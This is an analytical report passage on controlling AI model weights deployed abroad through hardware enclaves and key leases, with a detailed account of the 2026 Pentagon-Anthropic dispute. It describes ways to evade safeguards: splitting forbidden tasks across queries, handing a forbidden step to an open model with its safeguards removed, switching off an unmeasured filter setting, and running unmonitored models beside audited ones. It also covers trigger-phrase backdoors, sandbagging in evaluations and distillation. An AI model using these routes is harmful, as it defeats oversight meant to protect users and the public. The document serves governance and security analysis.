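The easiest improvement is an independent verifier, which checks attestations in place of the maker's online service. If the verifier has stored the certificates it needs, the maker can't halt every key release just by ceasing to respond. Intel sells a service called Trust Authority, which Unmitigated Risk describes as independent of the cloud provider. That helps against a dishonest host, but it doesn't limit Intel's own power. Any verifier also has to start from the maker's master certificate, so it can't recognise a false certificate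 that the maker has properly signed. Even so, verifiers are hard to run. In a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, 84 per cent of organisations called checking attestations their top challenge, and few vendors publish the reference values a verifier needs.

Public logs would make a secret government order harder to carry out. Apple already keeps a public log for its Private Cloud Compute software. If chip makers logged every firmware update and certificate, and key services refused anything missing from the log, everyone could see a special update for one processor or a second certificate for the same chip. The makers would have to agree to this, and a government that could order a false certificate might also forbid them to take part.

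Buying from two vendors protects against a stoppage by one maker. If half the servers in B used Intel processors and half used AMD's, a revocation by either maker would leave half the capacity, so the operator would need twice as many servers to keep a full service. The company would also have to build, audit and approve two versions of the program. The weights would be easier to steal, because a false certificate from either maker would be enough to get the key. And Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so any two of them would still be subject to the same government.

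Open chip designs would let outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions. Reviewers with access to AMD's design would have had a good chance of noticing a key copied from a published example, which Google's team found only by reverse-engineering the update process. But the parties couldn't check a chip as they can check software, by compiling it themselves and comparing hashes. They would have to cut open samples and trust that the rest were the same. Somebody would still hold the signing key, though the parties could divide it among themselves like the key to a model. Leading AI chips have secret designs, so this remedy would take years and require a willing manufacturer.

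Domestic chips remove the foreign maker altogether but perform much worse. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading maker, and that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. At those ratios, replacing 1,000 American chips would take about 5,000 of Huawei's, or 17,000 in 2027. McGuire supports export controls, and raw power is only a rough guide to how many answers a chip can serve.

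An operator that switches to chips made in B to escape the foreign maker's lock could lose the foreign model as well as performance. B's government can control the root of trust in those chips, so the company in A would have no reason to send its key to them. A maker in a third country that neither government controls would suit both sides better, if one made chips good enough to run the model.

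## Does holding the key decide what the model does?

The key holder decides whether a model may start on the operator's servers. It also chooses which program receives the key, so it can set in advance the weights and surrounding software that the model's behavior depends on. The model's effects also depend on what people do with its answers, which the key holder cannot control once they leave the enclave.

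### Rules the key can enforce

A provider that runs a model in its own data centre can apply its rules to every question. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, for example, relies on filters that OpenAI runs itself. The copy in country B runs on the operator's machines, so the company in country A has to put its rules inside the enclave and release the key only if the enclave is running them.

Several things besides the weights affect an answer. The serving code runs the model, and the system prompt gives it standing instructions before each question. A filter, often a smaller model, blocks some questions or answers. Logging rules determine what the program records, and usage limits cap how much it answers. All of these are files, so the measurement can cover them. If the operator deletes the filter's line blocking questions about explosives, the measurement changes and the altered program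 gets no key.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud running a language model inside an Intel-protected virtual machine, under a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Microsoft's September 2024 post, *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, instead describes AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and a policy that lists the container images allowed to run, with each one's start command, environment variables and privileges. The post doesn't mention the system prompt, though the policy would cover a prompt stored in one of those images.

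The measurement covers this policy, so a virtual machine with a different policy gets no key. Software inside the enclave then rejects any instruction from the data centre's control system that the policy doesn't allow. Azure's filter for harmful content is a separate service that must pass attestation to get its own key. These keys decrypt customers' questions, not the weights, but a key holder could protect weights in the same way. The key service checks attestations by fixed rules. Under Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, a value in the attestation must equal the one in the policy, and a missing value counts as a failure.

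Bicakci proposes a similar arrangement for a funding agency that uses a model to help score grant applications. Applicants want evidence that the agency applied its declared scoring rules, and the agency wants to keep the rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. The measurement would cover the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the serving software, and the agency would publish their hashes in advance. The enclave would then sign a record linking each application to the measurement and the score. Bicakci hasn't reported building it, and he cautions that the record would show that the agency applied its rules consistently, even if the rules were unfair.

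The same caution applies to filters. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put a public filter inside an Amazon enclave and let users check that it had processed a reply. Replies took 34 per cent longer on average. When the team changed a line of the filter, the check detected the change all ten times. But one of the filters they used, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages in a test set, and 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were harmless.

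Publishing the filter lets users verify it, but it also lets a dishonest developer practise getting around it. The company in A could encrypt its filter along with the weights, and then neither the operator nor the bank in B could see what the filter blocks.

Rules are easier to enforce when a program can check them exactly. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, tested this on agents, programs that let a model act by sending emails or running commands. Before an agent starts, a planning model lists, in order, the actions the task requires. A monitor inside the enclave blocks any action that isn't next on the list, and the enclave signs a record of every decision. In tests with three models, the monitor blocked every unauthorised action they attempted. The system added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

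Duddu and colleagues also had the monitor block disclosures that break European or American privacy law, a rule that takes judgement to apply. A hospital's agent may send a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment, but sending the same results to a marketing firm may be illegal. A language model judged the disclosures. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the models but only 81.8 per cent of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked between 4 and 10 per cent of the lawful ones. The tools in these tests returned placeholder data, so real cases could be harder to judge. A key holder can therefore hold the operator quite firmly to a token limit or a list of permitted tools, but a ban on "harmful" requests depends on how well the filter interprets it.

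### What the measurement can miss

A rule binds the operator only if the measurement covers everything that could switch the rule off. A server loads the weights after it boots, when the processor has already finished measuring, so the measurement doesn't cover them directly. Tinfoil, which runs AI models in enclaves, puts a hash of the weights in a configuration file that the measurement covers. Its enclave rejects any weights that don't match the hash.

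Smaller gaps in measurement are easier to overlook. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty to limit AI development, but the essay doesn't necessarily represent the institute's view. It cites an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits that found such gaps in WhatsApp's design for private AI. For example, an approved program might check a setting called "filter" when it starts. If the operator supplies the settings and the measurement doesn't cover them, the operator can switch the filter from "on" to "off" without changing the program. The measurement still matches, so the key service releases the key to a model with no filter.

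The measurement also describes the program only at launch, so an attacker who finds a security hole in the enclave's operating system could alter the program afterwards. In Duddu and colleagues' design, the Intel report doesn't directly show that the restrictions on each agent's system calls (its requests to the operating system) took effect, a related gap they leave to future work.

### Proving facts about a secret model

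The company in A can also prove things about its model without revealing it, which is called property attestation. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for language models. An enclave hashes all of a job's inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs the hashes. An outsider can then check that a model came from a particular starting model, dataset and training settings, that a test score belongs to a particular model, or that a particular model produced an answer. These proofs can be chained, so the bank could confirm that the model answering its questions is the one that went through a declared course of safety training.

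Large datasets are harder to hash because they stay on a disk that the operator controls. Training programs also read the records in random order, so an ordinary hash of the sequence would differ every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the enclave reads it, multiply the hashes together, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If three records hash to 3, 5 and 7 and the fixed number is 97, the product is 105 and the remainder is 8, whatever order the records arrive in. The real system uses a number 2,048 bits long instead of 97. Each record is hashed together with its position in the dataset, so the result changes if the operator swaps two records.

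The team tested this on one server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. The largest model had eight billion parameters, and the only one they trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million.

| Job | Share of total time spent on the proof |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% with the dataset in memory, 5.6% with it on disk |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | About 2% at most |
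| Scoring a model on a standard test | 0.1% to 11% |
| A chat of 50 questions | 4% to 11% |
| A single answer | 46% to 66% |

The last row understates the delay because the percentages are shares of the total. The proof roughly tripled the time for one answer from Llama-3.1-8B, from 14.5 seconds to 43. Nearly all the extra time was spent hashing 15 gigabytes of weights, which a server needs to do only when it loads them. At that speed, hashing the company's terabyte would take about half an hour each time a server starts.

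A proof of this kind is only as informative as the property it establishes. For example, a signed score shows that the model was run on the test, but someone still has to judge whether the test was good.

### Where the answers go

The approved program can refuse a question, but it can't control how people use its answers. Suppose the company forbids fraud, and somebody in B asks for a polite message from a bank's IT department reminding staff to confirm their passwords. The message could be a real reminder or a way to steal passwords, and the enclave receives the same question in both cases.

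The operator's software can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose the rules forbid political surveillance, and a ministry in B wants a list of everyone who has criticised the government online. Its program sends the model a million posts, one at a time, and asks whether each writer approves of a certain policy, as a polling firm might. An ordinary database outside the enclave then matches the answers to names. No question mentions surveillance, so a filter that examines one question at a time has nothing to block.

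A filter could look for patterns across many questions, but it would have to store them, which conflicts with the privacy that attracts customers such as the bank. Microsoft's service discards each question after answering it. Gloria Z suggests a compromise in which the program inside the enclave passes suspicious material to a second private system, which decides what to do without showing the material to the company. This second system might well detect a million similar questions from one account, but the operator could spread them over thousands of accounts, and in B the operator probably decides who gets an account.

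A custodian that is also the user can get round a refusal more simply by using another model. It could give the difficult, innocent-looking steps to the sealed model and the forbidden step to one of the open models from Moonshot or Xiaomi, after training away that model's safeguards. The company's refusals stop the custodian only if no open model can do the forbidden step well enough, so they will restrict less as open models improve.

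### Training an imitation

Some of the model's value also leaves the enclave through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and a competitor can do it too without getting the weights.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. By September it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba, according to Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026).

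The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese firms. It says they took billions of tokens of answers from American models, which significantly shortened their development and cut their training costs. The agencies call the practice the core of these firms' strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much it contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses. There is good evidence that developers collect answers on a very large scale, but weaker evidence of how much of a model's ability they get that way.

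The Chinese firms had to get past regional bans and account checks, but the operator in B has permission to use the model and could ask as many questions as its servers can answer. Even if the enclave hides the bank's conversations, the operator can pose as a customer and record its own. A usage limit would slow it down. Under a licence for ten million tokens a day, collecting one billion tokens would take at least 100 days, even if the operator served nobody else. But the same limit would restrict honest customers, and the company couldn't take back what the operator had already collected.

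An operator that illicitly distilled the model would have a weaker version that runs without a key. Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### A program the custodian cannot inspect

The operator also takes risks, because it hosts weights, and perhaps code, that it can't read. In the arrangement NVIDIA's *Scope* describes, the customer can't read the weights, and the model provider gets no customer data, answers or usage records without permission. The enclave keeps the weights unreadable, but protecting the customer's information depends on the program. NVIDIA doesn't cover security flaws in the code that runs the model, or the malicious guest images already mentioned.

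An operator that can't read the program can still restrict it. For some OpenAI models, whose serving code is proprietary, Microsoft may rely on such restrictions instead of a public review of the source. The program runs with few privileges, its file system is read-only apart from some temporary memory, and all its traffic passes through a gateway that connects only to other attested services. The operator in B can also block, from outside the program, every connection except those for customers, keys and lease renewals, which would make it much harder to leak the bank's questions.

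Network limits don't affect what the model writes. A model could give sound answers to nearly everyone but write insecure code whenever a question contained a certain phrase. The hash would match, because this would be the approved model. Testing would probably miss the behaviour too. If the trigger were three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possible phrases, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 2,700 years. Being able to read the weights wouldn't settle the matter either, because nobody can yet work out everything a model will do from its weights.

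A company with a reputation to protect has little reason to plant such a trigger. But a government that could secretly order a chip maker to sign something might give the model's developer a similar order. B's ministries would have to consider that before relying on the model.

Updates are a more ordinary risk. Microsoft's staff can change the confidential service at any time if they first record the change in a public log. Microsoft thinks it would be impractical to wait for every user to approve an urgent fix. The log lets auditors examine each version and makes it hard to serve one customer a different one, but it doesn't let customers keep the old version.

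The company in A could also force an update by withdrawing approval of the old version and letting its lease run out. If the new version refused questions the old one answered, or described B's politics differently, the operator would have to accept it or do without the model.

The operator could ask for a say in which versions of the model run. The key service might accept a new version only if both parties had signed it, and keep the old one valid for, say, 90 days. That would protect customers in B from sudden changes, but it would also keep a version with a known security flaw in use. An exception for security fixes would need a neutral party to decide what counts as a fix, because otherwise the company could call any change a fix.

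### What an auditor could settle

An independent auditor could answer some of these questions without either side giving up its secrets. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model provider and the auditor load encrypted weights and tests into one enclave, much as the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic did with GPT-2. The program runs the tests in a sandbox and publishes only an overall score and signed hashes of the model and the tests. A customer's software can later check that the model answering its questions is the one that received the score. In the running example, B's regulator could test the model with questions the company had never seen, so the company couldn't have trained the model to pass them.

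The prototype was expensive because Amazon's enclaves had no GPU. Running a shrunken version of Llama-3.1-8B cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times, which matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a GPU with a confidential mode and got the proof down to 11 per cent of the time or less, so price is unlikely to be the obstacle for models that fit on one such chip.

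A score still wouldn't rule out a hidden trigger, for the reason given above. Schnabl and colleagues also list deliberate underperformance by models during evaluations as a problem with audits, and an enclave does nothing to address it.

Gloria Z observes that the auditor can also check the software the way a customer's own program does, by requesting an attestation and examining the code behind the measurement. This would show whether the approved program is running and whether it applies its rules on access, filtering and logging. The auditor wouldn't need to read anybody's conversations.

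Gloria Z identifies a larger gap for anyone who wants to police a whole data centre. The host can start a second virtual machine beside the audited one and run a different, unmonitored model in it, and neither machine can inspect the other. In the essay's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Diverting 1 per cent of them provides 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. Measuring electricity and network traffic or repeating randomly chosen computations might expose the cheating, but Gloria Z considers the problem unsolved.

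This gap is less serious for the key holder than for a treaty inspector. The second virtual machine can't run the company's model unless it also gets the key, so the company can count every running copy from its log of key releases, if nobody has forged an attestation. That log doesn't help an inspector who wants to know everything the operator computes, because the operator can run open models without a key.

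The table below shows how much of each of the four powers the key holder has if the hardware withstands attacks by the operator. Use has two rows because a party can control permission to run the model without controlling its answers.

| Power | Does the key holder gain it? | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Use: whether the model answers, and under which rules | In part | The operator must also run the machine, and filters make mistakes |
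| Use: what people do with the answers | Not at all | Hidden purposes, divided tasks, work passed to other models |
| Copy | In part | Imitations trained on the answers |
| Change | In full, for the weights, system prompt, filters and limits, unless it agrees to share approval | The operator's own software around the model |
| Stop | In full, once the lease runs out | Keeping the model running if the operator switches it off |

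## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about control after delivery?

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over who controls a model after delivery. The Department was running Anthropic's Claude on networks that Anthropic couldn't reach. Anthropic insisted on two limits on how the Department could use the model. The Department argued that Anthropic was claiming a veto over military operations, and it banned Claude from its supply chain.

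### Two forbidden uses

The fullest account of the facts is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms.

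Anthropic's policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The Department accepted these terms at first and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on weapons and domestic surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans.

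On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The company replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

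The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. His formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes that define a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage or other malicious interference with government systems. The Department's offices had 180 days to remove Claude.

### A veto on paper

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" and could disable Claude or secretly alter it, even during combat.

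He later explained part of this in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with a software supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

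If Michael's account of the meeting is right, Anthropic claimed a kind of veto, because the Department would have needed its consent for two categories of use. But that veto existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy by technical means and couldn't see how the Department used the model. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each question a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

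### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Anthropic said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". It said its staff can't log into a Department system to change or disable a running model, and that it can't push changes the Department hasn't approved. The brief describes Claude as running in a "government-secure enclave", which here means a closed government network, not the hardware enclaves described earlier. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, gave a similar account in a March declaration, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026).

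A delivered model also stays the same until somebody replaces it. To update Claude, Anthropic trains a new model and offers it to the Department. According to the brief, the government tests, evaluates and approves every model before using it in operations. Lin's order adds that the cloud companies hosting the model take part in the testing, which Anthropic neither runs nor supervises. Anthropic engineers with security clearances can work on a deployed model only with the Department's permission and under its supervision.

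Anthropic had an interest in giving this account, but the government's conduct supports it. In the California case, the government offered no evidence to rebut it and stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off. Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, which would have been reckless if he had thought the company could shut them down during an operation.

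Anthropic has much more influence before delivery, because it trains the model and shapes what it will refuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its questions, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov is trained to refuse less. Anthropic can also decline to supply the next model, and the Department's existing copy would then slowly fall behind newer models.

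### The government's best argument

On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration of 24 March dropped the shutdown claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future version, and they were telling Lin that real-time access wasn't the Department's true concern.

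Lin treated the change as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. They may well have been, but the second argument is technically stronger than the first. As the previous section explained, a developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase, and testing would probably miss this. Controlling installation doesn't help the Department much if it can't tell whether a model has been poisoned.

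At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the kill switch, because the Department would still be concerned that "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and argued that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

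The strongest version of the argument is that a military can't plan around a tool that its supplier may withhold or alter in wartime. Even a supplier that isn't hostile might do this if it believed a lawful order was wrong, and Anthropic had said publicly that it believed this about two kinds of order. Soldiers might already be relying on the model by the time the Department discovered a problem.

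In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over lawful military uses. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company".

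These are good reasons to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed the Department's right to do, but weaker reasons to treat the company as a potential saboteur. Anthropic pointed out in its brief that a real saboteur would have signed the Department's terms and kept quiet. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the fear of poisoning applies to every supplier. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

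### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. The table gives the main rulings.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Lin temporarily blocks the president's order and the first designation |
| 8 April | Washington | The appeals court refuses to suspend the second designation |
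| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Washington | The appeals court upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

After the refusal in April, Anthropic remained shut out of the Department's contracts but could still work with other agencies. Defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage how the Department obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". But they expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly.

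In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found no reasonable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model. Her ruling didn't require the Department to use Claude.

In September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

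On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority took its definitions of key terms from a dictionary even though Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Until it does, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, while the second designation keeps Claude out of the Department's systems and its contractors' Pentagon work.

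### OpenAI's different bargain

On the day Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, two of them close to Anthropic's and a third covering high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. But OpenAI agreed to let the Department use its models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

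OpenAI relies on technical control instead. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs and updates the filters and keeps "full discretion" over them. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and the company can end the contract if the Department breaks its terms.

The limits in OpenAI's contract are looser than Anthropic's. The contract forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. On 2 March, the two sides added language that rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

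OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only service can't power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. That seems too confident, since a drone with a reliable radio link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre unless an enemy jammed the signal.

| Power | Claude Gov on the Department's networks | OpenAI's models under its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The Department. The contract bans two uses, but Anthropic can't see or block them | The Department, for lawful purposes, through filters that OpenAI runs |
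| Copy | Safeguards unpublished. Anthropic hands the model to the Department or its main contractor | Safeguards unpublished. No copies on devices in the field |
| Change | Anthropic trains each new version, and the Department decides whether to install it | OpenAI updates the filters at its own discretion |
| Stop | The Department. Anthropic can only withhold future models | The Department. OpenAI can end the contract after a breach, and could probably block requests through its filters |

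OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is probably true of technical controls, if the filters work as OpenAI describes. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He runs a competitor and had just lost the business, but his criticism has some basis, because filters can miss a forbidden task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces.

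The Department therefore rejected the supplier with less technical control and accepted the one with more. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Yet OpenAI's filters can block a request, and Anthropic ran nothing on the Department's networks that could do so. The most likely explanation is that the Department cared more about which lawful uses a supplier said it would refuse, and how publicly it said so, than about who ran the software.

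### Why a lock can cost a supplier the contract

If Anthropic had instead protected Claude Gov with a key and a short lease, as Google appears to do with the connected version of Gemini, it could have stopped renewing the lease after Hegseth's announcement. Claude would then have stopped working on the Department's networks within the hour. Michael warned that Anthropic might shut the model off in the middle of an operation, and with a lease that would have been possible. Anthropic could have promised never to do it, but it couldn't have told the court that it had no kill switch.

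The dispute suggests that a lock designed to protect weights from a custodian can itself give a state a reason to reject the supplier. This is an inference, because no court has considered such a case. Even a state that trusts the supplier's intentions has to consider that the connection could fail, the supplier could go bankrupt, or an intruder could steal the key.

OpenAI's agreement shows that a supplier can sometimes keep some technical control and still make a sale. The September ruling shows that lacking such control doesn't guarantee protection from designation either, since the judges upheld the designation of Anthropic, which said it couldn't touch its model after delivery. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. CCIA,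 a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. If CCIA's reading is right, the government would have an even easier case against a supplier that keeps a shutdown key.

A supplier could reduce the problem by protecting the weights against copying without keeping the power to stop the model. The key could stay inside the hardware enclave, with no lease to renew and no connection to the supplier. The Department could then run the model indefinitely without being able to read the weights, provided that the hardware withstood attacks by a custodian with a state's resources. The Department would still have to accept any rules the supplier had built into the approved program, and might insist on reading them first. Google's air-gapped version of Gemini may already work this way.

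A defence ministry in country B would have more reason than the Pentagon to object to a supplier's key. The American government could at least try to use the Defense Production Act to make an American company renew a lease. The ministry in B would have no such power over the company in A, and A's government might order the company to refuse.

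## How much political leverage does the key give?

A party's leverage is the loss it can impose by refusing to cooperate, minus the loss it would suffer by refusing. The company in country A can refuse to release or renew the key, and the operator in country B can refuse to run the machines, so the model runs only if both cooperate.

If either the company or the operator refuses to cooperate, the model stops running in B. The operator then loses the use of it, and the company loses the operator's payments. The side that can better bear the interruption therefore has the leverage, but it can't give the other side orders. It can only offer to end the interruption on its own terms.

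The operator's veto is faster and more reliable than the company's. The operator can switch off a server in seconds, and the company cannot get around that. The company has to wait for the key's lease to run out before its own veto takes effect, and the operator may be able to break the protection on the weights.

B's government doesn't automatically share the operator's veto. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that American officials couldn't lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly, even to stop a dangerous AI system. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Another government might face fewer legal limits, but backup generators could still keep the servers running. To be sure of stopping the model, B's government would need the operator's help or its own people in the building.

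### What a cut-off costs the operator

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the model earns the operator $1 million a day after the operator has paid the company. The two countries quarrel, and the company withholds the key when no time is left on the lease. The crisis lasts 90 days. After 10 days the operator has a substitute running, perhaps an open model, that is worth 70 per cent as much.

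If the lock holds, the operator loses $10 million in the first 10 days. For the other 80 days it loses the 30 per cent difference, or $300,000 a day, which adds $24 million and brings the total to $34 million. If it breaks the lock on day 60, it loses the difference for only 50 days, and the total is $25 million. If it breaks the lock on day 3, it loses $3 million and never needs the substitute.

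| Case | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|
| Lock holds for all 90 days | $34 million |
| Operator breaks the lock on day 60 | $25 million |
| Operator breaks the lock on day 3 | $3 million |
| Lock holds, substitute worth 95 per cent | $14 million |
| Lock holds, substitute ready after one day | $27.7 million |
| Lock holds, crisis lasts 7 days | $7 million |
| Lock holds, crisis lasts a year | $116.5 million |

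The lock is worth most to the company before the substitute arrives, when each extra day it holds costs the operator $1 million. After that, each day costs $300,000. In a short crisis the operator's main concern is getting a substitute running quickly, but the quality of the substitute matters much more if the crisis is long.

The time left on a lease gives the operator advance notice. If the lease had 45 days to run when the company announced its refusal, the substitute would be ready long before the model stopped. The operator would then lose $300,000 a day for the last 45 days, or $13.5 million.

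An operator can decrypt the weights after a cut-off only if it can still get the key, which might be sealed in a chip on site or released by the company's key service in response to a forged attestation. An operator that expects a dispute would do better to extract the weights secretly beforehand. It would then lose almost nothing in a cut-off, and the company would find out only when its threat failed. If the company thought there was an even chance of this, it should expect a cut-off to cost the operator about $17 million, not $34 million.

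### The cut-off of June 2026

The nearest real case involved an online service, not a locked copy abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The government feared that attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique it had seen found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

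Access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days later. For many users the loss was probably small, because a near substitute was available at once. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions would run on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. In the terms of the example, the substitute was probably worth well over 70 per cent. A government that cut off every model from every American supplier would do far more damage, and customers couldn't count on the other suppliers. DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

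The order seems to have influenced the American supplier, which faced the loss and then offered concessions, more than it influenced any foreign government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. When the controls ended, it promised to give federal authorities its leading models before release and to set up research teams to address the government's concerns. Some of this cooperation wasn't new, since the government had already helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

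### What refusing costs the key holder

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the operator pays the company in A $200,000 a day. Refusing for 90 days costs the company $18 million and the operator $34 million, so the company's leverage is $16 million. If the operator breaks the lock on day 60, that leverage falls to $7 million. If the operator breaks it on day 3, the company loses $15 million more than the operator does and permanently loses control of the model. If the operator paid $400,000 a day, refusing would cost the company $36 million, which exceeds the operator's $34 million loss even if the lock never breaks.

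The company also loses any capacity it paid for in B, which the operator can turn over to a rival's model.

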